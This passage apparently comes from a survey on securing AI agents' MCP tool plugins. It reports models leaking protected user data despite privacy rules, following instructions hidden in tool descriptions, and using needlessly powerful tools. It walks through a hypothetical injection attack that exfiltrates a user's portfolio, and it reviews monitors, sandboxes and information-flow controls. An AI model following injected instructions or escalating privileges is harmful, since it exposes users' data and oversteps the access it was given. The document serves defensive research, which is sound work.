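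An allowlist controls which tools the model can call, but not what the model puts in those calls. Annotations guarantee even less, because they can be false, and even an accurate one doesn't help the model resist instructions hidden in a calendar event. The maintainers of Model Context Protocol therefore advise host developers to rely on "deterministic controls" for safety guarantees. These are ordinary software that produces the same result for the same call, regardless of the text in the prompt. For example, a blocked network connection stays blocked even if the model concludes from an article that the connection is urgent.

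Telling a model to protect data is less reliable than limiting what its tool calls can do. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, gave five models an invented user's age, gender, income and occupation, then asked for a tool call containing a neutral product offer. Most prompts also included text pressing for the personal details. The prompt contained a privacy rule in 90 of the 120 sessions, and in 40 of those 90 the model still copied at least one protected detail into the call. Under the strictest rule, which banned all four details and took precedence over any memo, the two DeepSeek models leaked nothing, but the three Claude models leaked details in 8 of 18 sessions.

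### Isolating files and network connections

A hypothetical attack shows what each mechanism can stop. A user asks whether the latest news about Apple affects their shares. The agent reads the user's portfolio and fetches an article with `get_company_news`. The article contains a prompt injection that leads the model to call `send_report`, an undisclosed tool, with a stranger's address and a list of the user's holdings.

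Isolation limits the files a tool's code can open and the connections it can make. The operating system or a container enforces these limits regardless of the tool's name or description. Claude Code can confine shell commands this way. Anthropic gives approval fatigue as one reason, since boundaries set in advance can replace a prompt for every command. OpenClaw's default container has no network access, a read-only root file system and no administrator account. If a command must run in a sandbox but none is configured, OpenClaw reports a failure instead of running it on the host.

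If the code for `send_report` ran in that container, the call would fail when the code tried to reach a mail server, even though nobody knew about the tool. But the container would also stop `get_company_news` from fetching articles, so the user would have to allow some connections. Allowing only the news service would still block the email. If the user also allowed a mail server so that the agent could send legitimate reports, the stranger's email could use the same connection. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a sandbox can't prevent harmful actions within the permissions it grants.

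OpenClaw's sandbox doesn't cover native plugins, so it wouldn't stop a call to `send_report` if a native plugin provided that tool. OpenClaw also lets users exempt tools from an ordinary sandbox through the `tools.elevated` setting. If a remote MCP server provided `send_report`, isolation on the user's computer could block the connection to that server but couldn't confine the server's code.

### Checking each call before it runs

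A checker can distinguish between two emails that use the same mail server. Dong and colleagues designed one that examines calls after the model writes them and before the tool runs. They call it a reference monitor, and it relies on trusted records that the model can't change. A tool's record gives its destination and the inputs it may receive, and each protected piece of data has a record of its source and permitted uses. The current task supplies the purpose.

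For the call to `send_report`, the monitor would work through these steps:

1. It looks up the tool and rejects the call if it has no record of it.
2. It checks that the tool may receive each of the inputs.
3. It searches the inputs, including nested fields, for protected data and finds the user's holdings.
4. It checks whether the holdings may go to this destination, in this field, for this purpose. They may not, so it blocks the call.

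An undisclosed tool would normally fail at the first step, and even if an administrator had added it to the records, a call to it could still fail at the fourth. The monitor can also remove data or request confirmation. A confirmation applies to a hash of the complete call, so the model can't get approval for one address and then substitute another.

The monitor recognises exact copies of protected data and the results of conversions recorded in advance, such as the customer tier "premium" derived from a particular income. But the model might describe the holdings as "mostly technology shares, with a large position in Apple". This reveals much of the same information without copying it, and the monitor would probably let it through.

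Dong and colleagues tested the monitor on only 12 synthetic sessions. It blocked all 12 calls that copied protected profiles. In a second test, it blocked nine prohibited calls and ran all three permitted ones. The tests used prepared calls, complete records and a dummy destination, so they show that the code follows its rules, but not how well it would protect a working agent. The 120 sessions described earlier tested the models without the monitor.

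### Tightening the rules during a session

A host can also base its decision on what the agent has already read. Model Context Protocol quotes a proposal to treat a session as "tainted" once it contains untrusted content, and then to block any action that could send data out or require explicit approval for it. In the example, fetching the article would taint the session, so the later call to `send_report` would trigger an approval prompt even if the host hadn't noticed the injection.

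This rule works only if the host correctly identifies `get_company_news` as a tool that brings in outside text and `send_report` as one that can send data out. If the host relied on a false annotation for either tool, the call could go through without a prompt. The rule also applies to legitimate requests, such as emailing the article to a colleague. Prompting the user each time brings back the problem that people approve most of the prompts they see.

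Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, tighten the rules in response to private data. Their system is a proxy that sits between the agent and its MCP servers. It gives each piece of data a "budget", the set of things that a tool may do with it. When a tool combines data, the result keeps only the permissions that all the inputs share, within any limit set for the tool itself:

output budget = tool's limit ∩ first input's budget ∩ … ∩ last input's budget

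The symbol ∩ means the part that the sets have in common. With a tool that adds no limit of its own, a summary of the portfolio and the article would have this budget:

| Data | Show to the user | Save privately | Email to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share portfolio | Yes | Yes | No |
| News article | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | Yes | No |

ChainCaps would therefore block the email. Rewording the summary wouldn't help the attacker, because it would still have the portfolio's restrictions. If the budgets are correct and all the data passes through the proxy, no sequence of tools can give the data a permission that one of its original sources lacked. A user who wants to release the data needs a signed, single-use token for that request.

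ChainCaps can't determine which parts of the model's prompt influenced a call, so it applies the restrictions of everything the model has read. After the agent opens the portfolio, ChainCaps may also block an email about an unrelated meeting. More precise tracking is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that models paraphrase and summarise text, and that untrusted text can influence which tool the model chooses without appearing in the call. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) identifies a need for principled ways to relax such restrictions when it is safe.

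### What the tests found

Jiang and colleagues tested the ChainCaps proxy on 56 attacks and 26 ordinary tasks with five models, running each task three times. The proxy cut the attack success rate from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed 96% to 100% of the ordinary tasks. The attacks that still succeeded mostly involved actions the proxy couldn't fully inspect, such as writing a script to run later. On a harder set of ordinary tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% if it reset the restrictions between tasks.

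Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, compared several controls on real MCP servers in an isolated network. Per-call grants permit a particular caller to use a particular operation on a particular resource. A session budget restricts sending after the agent reads something sensitive, much as ChainCaps does. With handles, the model receives a reference to sensitive data instead of the text, and the runtime checks each transfer. Liu scripted the actions, so the results show what the controls do and not how often a model would attempt each action:

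| Action | Per-call grants | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write to a file without a grant | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret to a permitted web destination | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send a secret the caller already has as text | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Copy a secret with a missing or wrong label | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |
| Send an unrelated note after reading a secret | Completed | Refused | Completed |
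| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |

Per-call grants would stop `send_report` if nobody had granted it permission, but not if the user had allowed it to email any address. Handles look like the best compromise in the table, but they have a drawback not shown there. In a related test, the version that withholds sensitive text from the model also rejected a legitimate request to display the text to the user.

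Liu also tested per-call grants with live models on 24 simulated tasks. Without controls, a DeepSeek model carried out four of the attackers' goals, including a money transfer. Two systems that enforced the grants blocked every call aimed at the attackers' goals. But in 13 sessions, the agent failed to finish a task it had completed in the matching session without controls. Liu had based the grants on the benchmark's own solutions, which a real host would not have.

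*SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possible decision to reduce this kind of loss. It translates each call into a general type of action, such as sending a file, and classifies it as ready, waiting or forbidden. One rule forbids any action that changes something unless it follows from the user's request or an accepted change of plan. This rule should block the call to `send_report`, since the user asked only about news.

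SecureGARD's "waiting" decision is for calls that may be legitimate but lack evidence. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and an injected email supplies a false address labeled as verified. SecureGARD holds the call until the agent looks up Dora in the contacts. Her address there doesn't match the one in the email, so SecureGARD forbids the call.

Xiong and colleagues tested SecureGARD on three sets of simulated tasks with two models, the older GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash. No attack succeeded in any of the six combinations, but the cost in ordinary work varied widely:

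| Model and test set | Successful attacks without defence | Ordinary tasks completed without defence | Ordinary tasks completed with SecureGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 27.3% | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ASB | 49.1% | 51.7% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 50.0% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDojo | 2.8% | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, ASB | 10.5% | 23.7% | 35.3% |
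| Qwen3.8-Flash, AgentDyn | 2.2% | 73.3% | 26.7% |

SecureGARD looks like a good tradeoff for GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, where it even raised the share of legitimate tasks completed during attacks from 37.3% to 61.6%. For Qwen3.8-Flash on AgentDyn, it reduced the attack rate from 2.2% to zero but cut completed work by almost two-thirds, which would lead many users to turn it off.

The check on calls also provided only part of the protection. In 421 of 477 attacked runs with GPT-4o-mini, SecureGARD altered the text of at least one tool result before the model read it. The model proposed an action that matched the attacker's goal in only 38 runs. The check rejected or delayed such actions in 13 runs and let them through in 26 (the two groups overlap), but none of the attacks achieved its goal.

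*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss of usefulness for FlowSeal, which checks every call that writes or shares data. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the five other defences tested. But the attacks used ordinary requests, such as an invitation to fill in a shared document. The study didn't cover prompt injection or dishonest tools, so its results don't show what FlowSeal would do in the `send_report` example.

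### Proposals without experiments

Qu and colleagues set a standard for defences but don't test a system of their own. One of their four requirements, "Tool Integrity", is that a tool must do only what its documentation describes. Of the eleven existing defences they review, the six general ones don't address this requirement, because they were designed on the assumption that tools behave as described. The five made for OpenClaw address it only partly, through measures such as sandboxes and audits.

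The model's judgement also needs protecting, and checking its tool calls can't do that. Suppose the user asks the agent to buy shares in whichever company looks strongest, and the agent chooses a worthless one after reading a misleading article. Its call to `place_order` would have the right purpose, destination and data, so the host would have no reason to stop it unless the user had also set a spending limit or restricted which shares the agent could buy.

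*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a working host that allows, denies or requests confirmation for each tool call, but it offers case studies instead of measurements. In one case study, the agent can freely draft a reply to a customer but can send it only if the call includes a confidence score of at least 0.9. This rule is deterministic, but it relies on a score that the model supplies as one of the call's inputs, so an attacker who can influence the model may be able to influence the score too.

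### When the checker is wrong about a tool

All of these systems depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. If someone records `send_report` as a tool that only formats text, a checker may approve a call that sends an email. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious server can defeat ChainCaps by hiding an effect or declaring limits that are too generous.

A host can observe what a tool does before trusting its description. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs tools in isolation and compares the network abilities they declare with the connections they attempt. This could reveal that a supposed text formatter contacts a mail server. A malicious tool might still make only its declared connections during the test and add others later, so the host would also need to restrict the tool's connections in normal use.

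The problem is worse for an in-process plugin, because its code can bypass the checker. Liu's security model excludes malicious code in the host's process for this reason. The remedy is to enforce limits from outside that process. Qu and colleagues describe IronClaw, which runs untrusted tools in separate containers, and NemoClaw, which puts the whole OpenClaw agent in a sandbox with restricted network access. This sandbox also confines plugins, but a malicious plugin could still misuse any file or connection the agent needs.

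The host can't control the code that a remote server runs, only the data it sends to that server. For example, it can remove the list of the user's holdings from a request for a share price. But if the server needs that list to calculate the portfolio's value, the user has to trust the server's operator not to keep or sell the data. Neither a sandbox nor a checker on the user's computer can detect whether the operator does so.

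### Who writes the rules

Rules about data and destinations are harder to write than a list of tool names. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, ChainCaps blocked every attack when experts wrote the rules, but only 27.3% when the rules were naive. The naive rules also prevented half of the ordinary tasks. Qu and colleagues expect rules for individual tools to become impractical when an agent can use a large collection of third-party plugins.

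When the people writing the rules had a checklist to guide them, ChainCaps blocked 90.9% of attacks and every ordinary task still succeeded. Xiong and colleagues based their rules on general types of action, so they didn't need separate rules for each tool. When they added 24 rules learned from one set of tasks, the attack success rate on a different set fell from 4.3% to zero. Someone still has to match each new tool to the right type of action, but that is less work than writing a policy for it from scratch.

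### What the third view still needs from the second

A checker can't apply the right rule to a tool that nobody has classified. Dong and colleagues' monitor rejects unknown tools, which amounts to an allowlist. ChainCaps uses a tool's name and description to guess whether it might send or change something. This method flagged every such tool in the paper's collection, but also many harmless ones.

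Other proposals make the list an explicit part of the design. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) proposes that a privileged part of the system admit and classify each newly discovered tool before an agent can use it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a host that verifies a server's signature and then permits only the tools on a fixed list for that server. If the server later added `send_report`, the host would refuse to call it until someone added it to the list.

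The host uses these lists, unlike those in the second view, to select which rules to apply, so an expert can maintain them without asking every user to read every description. But they need pinning just as much, because a checker that identified `stock_quote` only by name would still treat it as a harmless price lookup after an update added a free-text input.

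## Whether models use tools the user did not expect

An undisclosed tool would do little harm if models ignored every tool that a request didn't need. Researchers have planted tools to test whether models ignore them. Models can't distinguish tools the user approved from other tools, so results for any added tool should also hold for an undisclosed one.

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) connected agents to a malicious MCP server, and 22.9% of their attacks succeeded. They tested 18 models with eleven agent frameworks (code libraries for building hosts) and with a direct connection without a framework. None of the frameworks checked a tool's description before passing it to the model.

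### What counted as a successful attack

Each agent in the study had two MCP servers. The legitimate server offered five tools for handling files and making web requests. The malicious server offered tools with planted instructions, usually in a description. The agent's folder contained a planted secret, and the user's request was harmless. Testing 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 setups produced 9,720 runs, of which 505 were excluded because of errors or incompatible combinations. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 runs (22.9%).

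The figure is correct, but it combines outcomes of very different seriousness:

| What happened | Runs | Share of successes | Share of scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the researchers' test server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request without the secret reached the test server | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent made a call that served the attack, but nothing reached the test server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

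In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server, which recorded the call but forwarded nothing. A real attacker could have kept whatever the call contained. In another 290 runs, the agent only read a planted file. The true rate of theft for these attacks is therefore probably between 2.8% and 22.9%.

The average also depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 465 runs with Claude Fable 5 but in 245 of 493 with Amazon Nova Pro. Across the three most resistant models, all from Anthropic, attacks succeeded in 1.3% of runs.

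Every scenario was an attack, so the 22.9% is not the chance that an ordinary plugin will cause harm. The results show how often models follow malicious text in a tool. But Shaikh and Montaruli did not test a harmless version of the added tool, so the results can't be used to separate the effect of the malicious text from the effect of having another tool.

The choice of framework made little difference on average. Eight frameworks and the direct connection had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The other three frameworks fell outside this range, though none because of a deliberate defence. Pydantic AI (16.6%) rejects duplicate tool names, which stopped 250 runs before the model received anything. AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. smolagents (34.4%) presents tools to the model as Python code, which seems to give attackers more opportunities.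 The framework could still matter for individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine setups with similar averages.

### What has changed since April 2025

This line of research began with demonstrations by the security company Invariant Labs. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, describes one in which a malicious server offered a tool for looking up a fact of the day and later changed the tool's definition. The new definition led the agent to misuse a separate WhatsApp server and send the user's message history to the attacker. The demonstration showed that such an attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work.

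At the time, hosts didn't normally display the part of a tool's description that contained the attack, and those that showed descriptions at first didn't tell users about later changes. The code editor Cursor asked users before sending the WhatsApp message, but it hid horizontal scrollbars, so the stolen text could be out of view beside a harmless greeting.

Some newer models resist these attacks much better. In the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, the success rate was 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. But the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3, so a user can't assume that a newer model makes an agent safer.

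The improvement in Claude may also be narrower than it looks, because the scenarios came from published techniques and newer models may have been trained on similar attacks. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 explicitly identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

In an earlier benchmark, *MCPTox* (2025), the average attack success rate was 36.5%. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) reports that *MCPTox* used 1,348 malicious cases built on 45 real servers, and that more capable models were often easier to exploit. The lower rate in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, 22.9%, doesn't show that agents became safer, because the two studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success. *MCPTox* counted calls that the model wrote, while Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent to have sent the call or contacted the test server.

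The frameworks have changed less than the models. When Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the frameworks' code in 2026, they found that none compared a tool's description with an earlier version. They sent five reports to four organisations, and all five were rejected. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, so installing a server in effect approves its tools. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit said that hosts should protect users by reviewing tool calls. Both left the checking to others, and a user whose host neither vets servers at installation nor reviews tool calls is protected only by the model's own judgement.

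### When one tool's description affects another tool

The malicious server's own tools couldn't contact the test server, so in the 742 runs where the test server received a request, the agent must have used the honest server's web tools. The malicious server's text therefore led the model to misuse the honest server's tools in at least 8.1% of scored runs.

A user who approves tools by name could have read and approved all five honest tools and still lost the secret. Refusing the malicious tool would have protected the secret, provided that the host also kept that tool's description out of the prompt, because the model can follow instructions in a tool's description without calling the tool.

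The same model can respond very differently depending on the host. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, ran GLM-5.3-Flash in seven hosts. In one comparison, an update to a text-cleaning tool added a request to its description for another tool call that the user's task didn't need. The model made an extra call in 297 of 300 tasks in Claude Code but in none of 300 in OpenCode, although both hosts passed the new description to the model.

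Kan and colleagues suggest that the hosts' own prompts and ways of organising work may explain the gap. This would fit with the other study, in which Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same system prompt and found small differences between frameworks. A success rate measured in one host is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even with the same model.

An extra call didn't always achieve the attacker's goal. When the goal was to replace a file's contents with specific text, the model in Claude Code changed the file in all 100 tasks but wrote the required text in only 23. The test software automatically approved calls when a host asked for confirmation, so the results don't show how many calls a careful user would have stopped. In all seven hosts, permissions granted earlier could remain in force after the tool's code changed.

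Instructions may influence a model less in a tool's description than in its results. *MCP-ITP* (2026) notes that attacks designed for tool results lose most of their effectiveness when moved into descriptions. *MCPTox* found the same with attacks from an older benchmark. Researchers therefore can't estimate the danger of a description by reusing an attack written for a web page or an email.

Legitimate tools also influence how models use other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for suspicious tool descriptions and tried it on 125 harmless ones from public servers. It flagged nine, six of them because they mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as to explain which of two file tools the model should use. The scanner caught only 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. A host that banned all references to other tools would remove useful guidance and still miss many attacks.

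### When the added tool is harmless

The most direct test of whether a tool's mere presence affects a model's answers involved no attacker. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 factual questions in ten subjects, first with no tool and then with a related tool that the question didn't need. Correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. When the researchers gave it a tool for looking up current weather, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. It called the unnecessary tool in only 7.8% of trials, so someone checking the log of tool calls would have missed most of the effect.

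Results for other models hardly changed. GPT-OSS 20B went from 95.8% to 94.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast from 99.6% to 100%. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 38.0% to 83.6% when given a short instruction explaining that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. The affected models seem to have wrongly treated the tool as defining their job.

Paturi and colleagues compared agents that had one tool with agents that had none. An agent that already has thirty tools may react differently to a thirty-first, particularly if the host's prompt describes a broad role. The experiment still shows that, in at least some models, adding a tool can change an agent's answers even if the tool never runs.

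Models may also call an added tool that can't help. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, gave five small open models 5,050 requests, each with a single unsuitable tool. In one example, the user asks about a PlayStation game, but the tool checks only Nintendo games. The title and region in the request still fit the tool's inputs.

When such details matched, the models tried to call the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, and adding more matching inputs raised the rate to as much as 90.4%. With randomly chosen tools, the rate never exceeded 0.16%. A small model asked to cancel a share order might likewise call `place_order` if it had no tool for cancelling, since both actions need a ticker and a quantity. The largest of the five models had 14 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to the much larger models that power many agents.

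In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) make the stronger claim that access to tools itself leads models to break rules. They tested two older open models in a simulated bank with a limit of 1,000 dollars per transfer, for 1,500 runs in total. Llama 3.1 70B respected the limit in conversation, but when it had a transfer tool it broke the rules, or tried to, in up to 85% of runs, depending on the type of request.

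This comparison is weak evidence about whether models use tools the user didn't expect. Without the tool, the model couldn't make a transfer, so Yu and colleagues compared what it wrote in one condition with what it did in the other. The transfer tool was also the one the task required. The results are still a good reason to test actions as well as answers.

### Choosing between tools that do the same job

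A plugin can also add a tool that duplicates one the agent already has, such as a second price lookup. Which of the two the model calls determines whose code runs and who receives the request.

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested how two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between tools. Wang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. In each trial, the model had to call exactly one of two tools, and every trial also ran with the tools in the opposite order. Adding four kinds of praise that made no checkable claims to a tool's description raised its share of the choices by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini.

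The order of the list mattered even more. When the two descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 86% of the time. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. Listing built-in tools before plugin tools might therefore lead one model to choose the built-in tools more often and another to choose the plugin tools more often.

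Praise sometimes led a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When the tool's limit was a number, such as a maximum file size that was too small, nano chose the tool in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with praise. Neither model chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language. Wang found this difference between numeric limits and region or language limits only after seeing the data, so it needs another test.

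Earlier studies found similar results. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description increased its use as much as tenfold. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested seven models on tools that did the same job and found that the models either fixated on one provider or favoured tools near the start of the list. *MCPXKIT* (2025) reports a success rate above 70% for a tool described as the best option, but from only ten runs. Because these studies measured different things, the direction they agree on is more useful than the size of any one effect.

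A plugin's author can therefore draw calls away from a built-in tool with ordinary sales language, which a scanner for hidden instructions isn't designed to flag. In Wang's exploratory tests, a "Sponsored" label reduced the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of five models, while a warning in the system prompt affected only one. Wang also found that listing numeric limits in separate fields and removing the sales text raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

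The models in Wang's experiment had to call one of the tools, so the experiment can't show how often a model would call an added tool if it could answer without one.

### Powerful tools that the task does not need

An added tool may do the same job as an existing one but with much more power. In one benchmark, the agent must change an employee's manager. Three tools make the change through the usual personnel process, while three others bypass it, for example by editing the company database directly. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs the more powerful ones.

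*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a benchmark of 544 scenarios with both ordinary and powerful tools. Each model had up to five turns per scenario. The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, but a second call would work. A model failed a scenario if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

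Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, repeated the test on eight models in October. They used the same scenarios and measure, so it is reasonable to compare the rates. They also counted every scenario in which a model used a powerful tool at any point:

| Model | Too early, Yang and colleagues | Too early, Parkinson and colleagues | At any point, Parkinson and colleagues |
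|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

Most models gave broadly similar results in both studies, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 55.9% to 12.9%. The two teams ran the models with different software and tool orders, which may explain some of the drop. In the second study, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, so its rate was low partly because it failed to finish some tasks.

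The original measure misses many uses of powerful tools, as the last column shows. Kimi K2.5 seldom counted as escalating too early because it usually tried all the ordinary tools first, but it still used a powerful tool in 87.3% of scenarios, when it could have repeated an ordinary call instead.

Models rarely started with a powerful tool. The five larger models in the second study did so in 0.2% to 3.3% of scenarios. When there were no errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios. An agent might therefore not use an undisclosed administrator tool for months, until the ordinary service has an outage. A user who tries a new plugin for an afternoon could easily miss the tool.

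Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of the tasks in these tests because it was cautious. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Some users would prefer that to an unexpected database edit, but others would find it frustrating.

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose needlessly powerful tools at higher rates. In each trial of the larger of its two tests, a model received one of 1,543 requests, a written guide to the task, and a full list of tools for email, shopping or files. The models chose tools with more power than the task needed in 43.8% to 61.2% of cases, with no attacker and no errors.

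These rates aren't comparable with those from ToolPrivBench. Li and colleagues counted a failure if the model selected any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even if that tool had little power. The models also only named the tools they would use, without calling them. If they had called them, some might have stopped after the first tool returned what the task required.

Telling models how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to every description, stating whether the tool could read, write or administer and rating its power from 1 to 10. For Qwen3.5-397B, the labels cut the rate of early escalation from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool at some point in 73.0% of scenarios. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after errors reduced that share to 39.3%.

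Another model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, drafted the labels without knowing which tools the benchmark counted as powerful, and two people each checked a sample. In a real host, a plugin's author might supply the labels, which would then be no more reliable than tool annotations. Even with honest labels and a clear instruction, Qwen3.5-397B used a tool it didn't need in almost two scenarios out of five. The host can rule out such calls only by leaving the tool off the model's list or blocking the call.

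## How often plugins bring tools or changes that users were not told of

Models can use tools their users never approved, but this causes trouble only if published plugins contain such tools. Counting these tools directly would require records of what each user knew and agreed to, which hosts seldom keep. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 measured what is easier to observe, such as whether a tool's description matches its code and how servers change between versions. Most cover MCP servers, whose code is often public.

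### Descriptions that don't match the code

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. About 11% of the tools had no description. For each of the other 17,030, an automated checker gave a Claude model the description and the code, including the functions the tool relied on. Because the wording of a question can sway a model's answer, the checker used one prompt to ask whether the description and code were consistent and another to ask whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, it used a third prompt to decide between them.

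The checker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it examined. About 35% of the servers (775) had at least one such tool.

In the most common kind of mismatch (35.4% of cases), the description included something that the code didn't do. This can be a harmless exaggeration, but one trading tool submitted orders without asking for the user's approval, even though it was described as asking first.

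Another 24.8% of the mismatches, about 473 tools or 2.8% of those examined, were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another, which should only have repeated a message, added a secret key to its reply. A user could have read both descriptions and approved both tools by name without learning this. Pinning the definitions wouldn't have helped, since they were misleading from the start. Blocking the PDF tool's network access would have stopped the upload.

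To measure the checker's errors, two researchers reviewed 400 results by hand, half of them flagged as mismatches. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, so Shi and colleagues report that 96% of the flags were correct and that the checker caught 97.5% of the real mismatches. The 97.5% figure is probably too high for the whole collection, because only a ninth of its tools were flagged, compared with half of the sample. If the checker also missed 5 in every 200 of the 15,123 unflagged tools, it missed about 380 mismatches and caught roughly 83%. About 13% of all the tools would then have mismatches, although five misses are too few for a reliable estimate.

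The study didn't investigate why the descriptions were wrong. An author may forget to update a description after changing the code, and the result can look the same as a deliberate lie. Just 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches, and mismatches within one server tended to be of the same type. Shi and colleagues suggest shared templates and habits as an explanation, which would point to carelessness more often than malice.

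These mismatches also involve tools that the servers openly offered. The study didn't compare the number of tools listed on a plugin's public page with the number its code registers, so it can't show how often plugins contain an undisclosed tool like `send_report`.

### What changes after installation

The public MCP registry can't be used to measure how often plugins bring tools that users were not told of, because its format has no field for a server's tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all of the registry's 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026, and none of the records listed tools. Someone who chooses a server from the registry has to find its tools elsewhere, and if a later version adds a tool, the registry won't list it.

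Kraishan therefore tracked what the registry does record. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the text or destination changed. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had rewritten their general description, and many such edits must be harmless.

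A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but changed their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but the registry can't distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the server of the change.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Many developers were probably correcting a listing they had just published, but a user's review of the first version might have been outdated the same day.

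*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked tools across versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and retired another 22.1%, while the average number of tools per server had risen. So new and altered tools are a normal part of using MCP servers.

Tools can also change while the version number stays the same. In *ProbeID* (2026), researchers sent the same requests to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools began to respond differently, although no server's recorded version changed. An eighth tool, which lists the folders a file server may open, gave a different answer because of a change on the researchers' own computer. A different response is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that anyone edited the tool.

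*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which tracked a registry for 89 days, argues that marketplaces would miss too many outdated descriptions if they tried to save effort by rechecking mainly the servers that have changed before. It recommends tying each approval to the exact content that someone reviewed and periodically checking the whole registry.

### The 59 tools that both read and act

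*I looked at 1,384 tools across 28 MCP servers*, an October 2026 post on the developer site dev.to, examined how often tools take in outside content and how often they take actions. Blanco (2026) describes the post in detail in *1.384 herramientas MCP analizadas*. The analysis used the open-source program AgentSploit on the source code of the 28 servers, all written in Python, as of 20 October.

AgentSploit classified 239 tools as sources, which bring in outside content, and 384 as sinks, which take actions with real effects. Both groups included the same 59 tools, or 4.3% of the total. Of the 28 servers, 14 would give an agent both sources and sinks.

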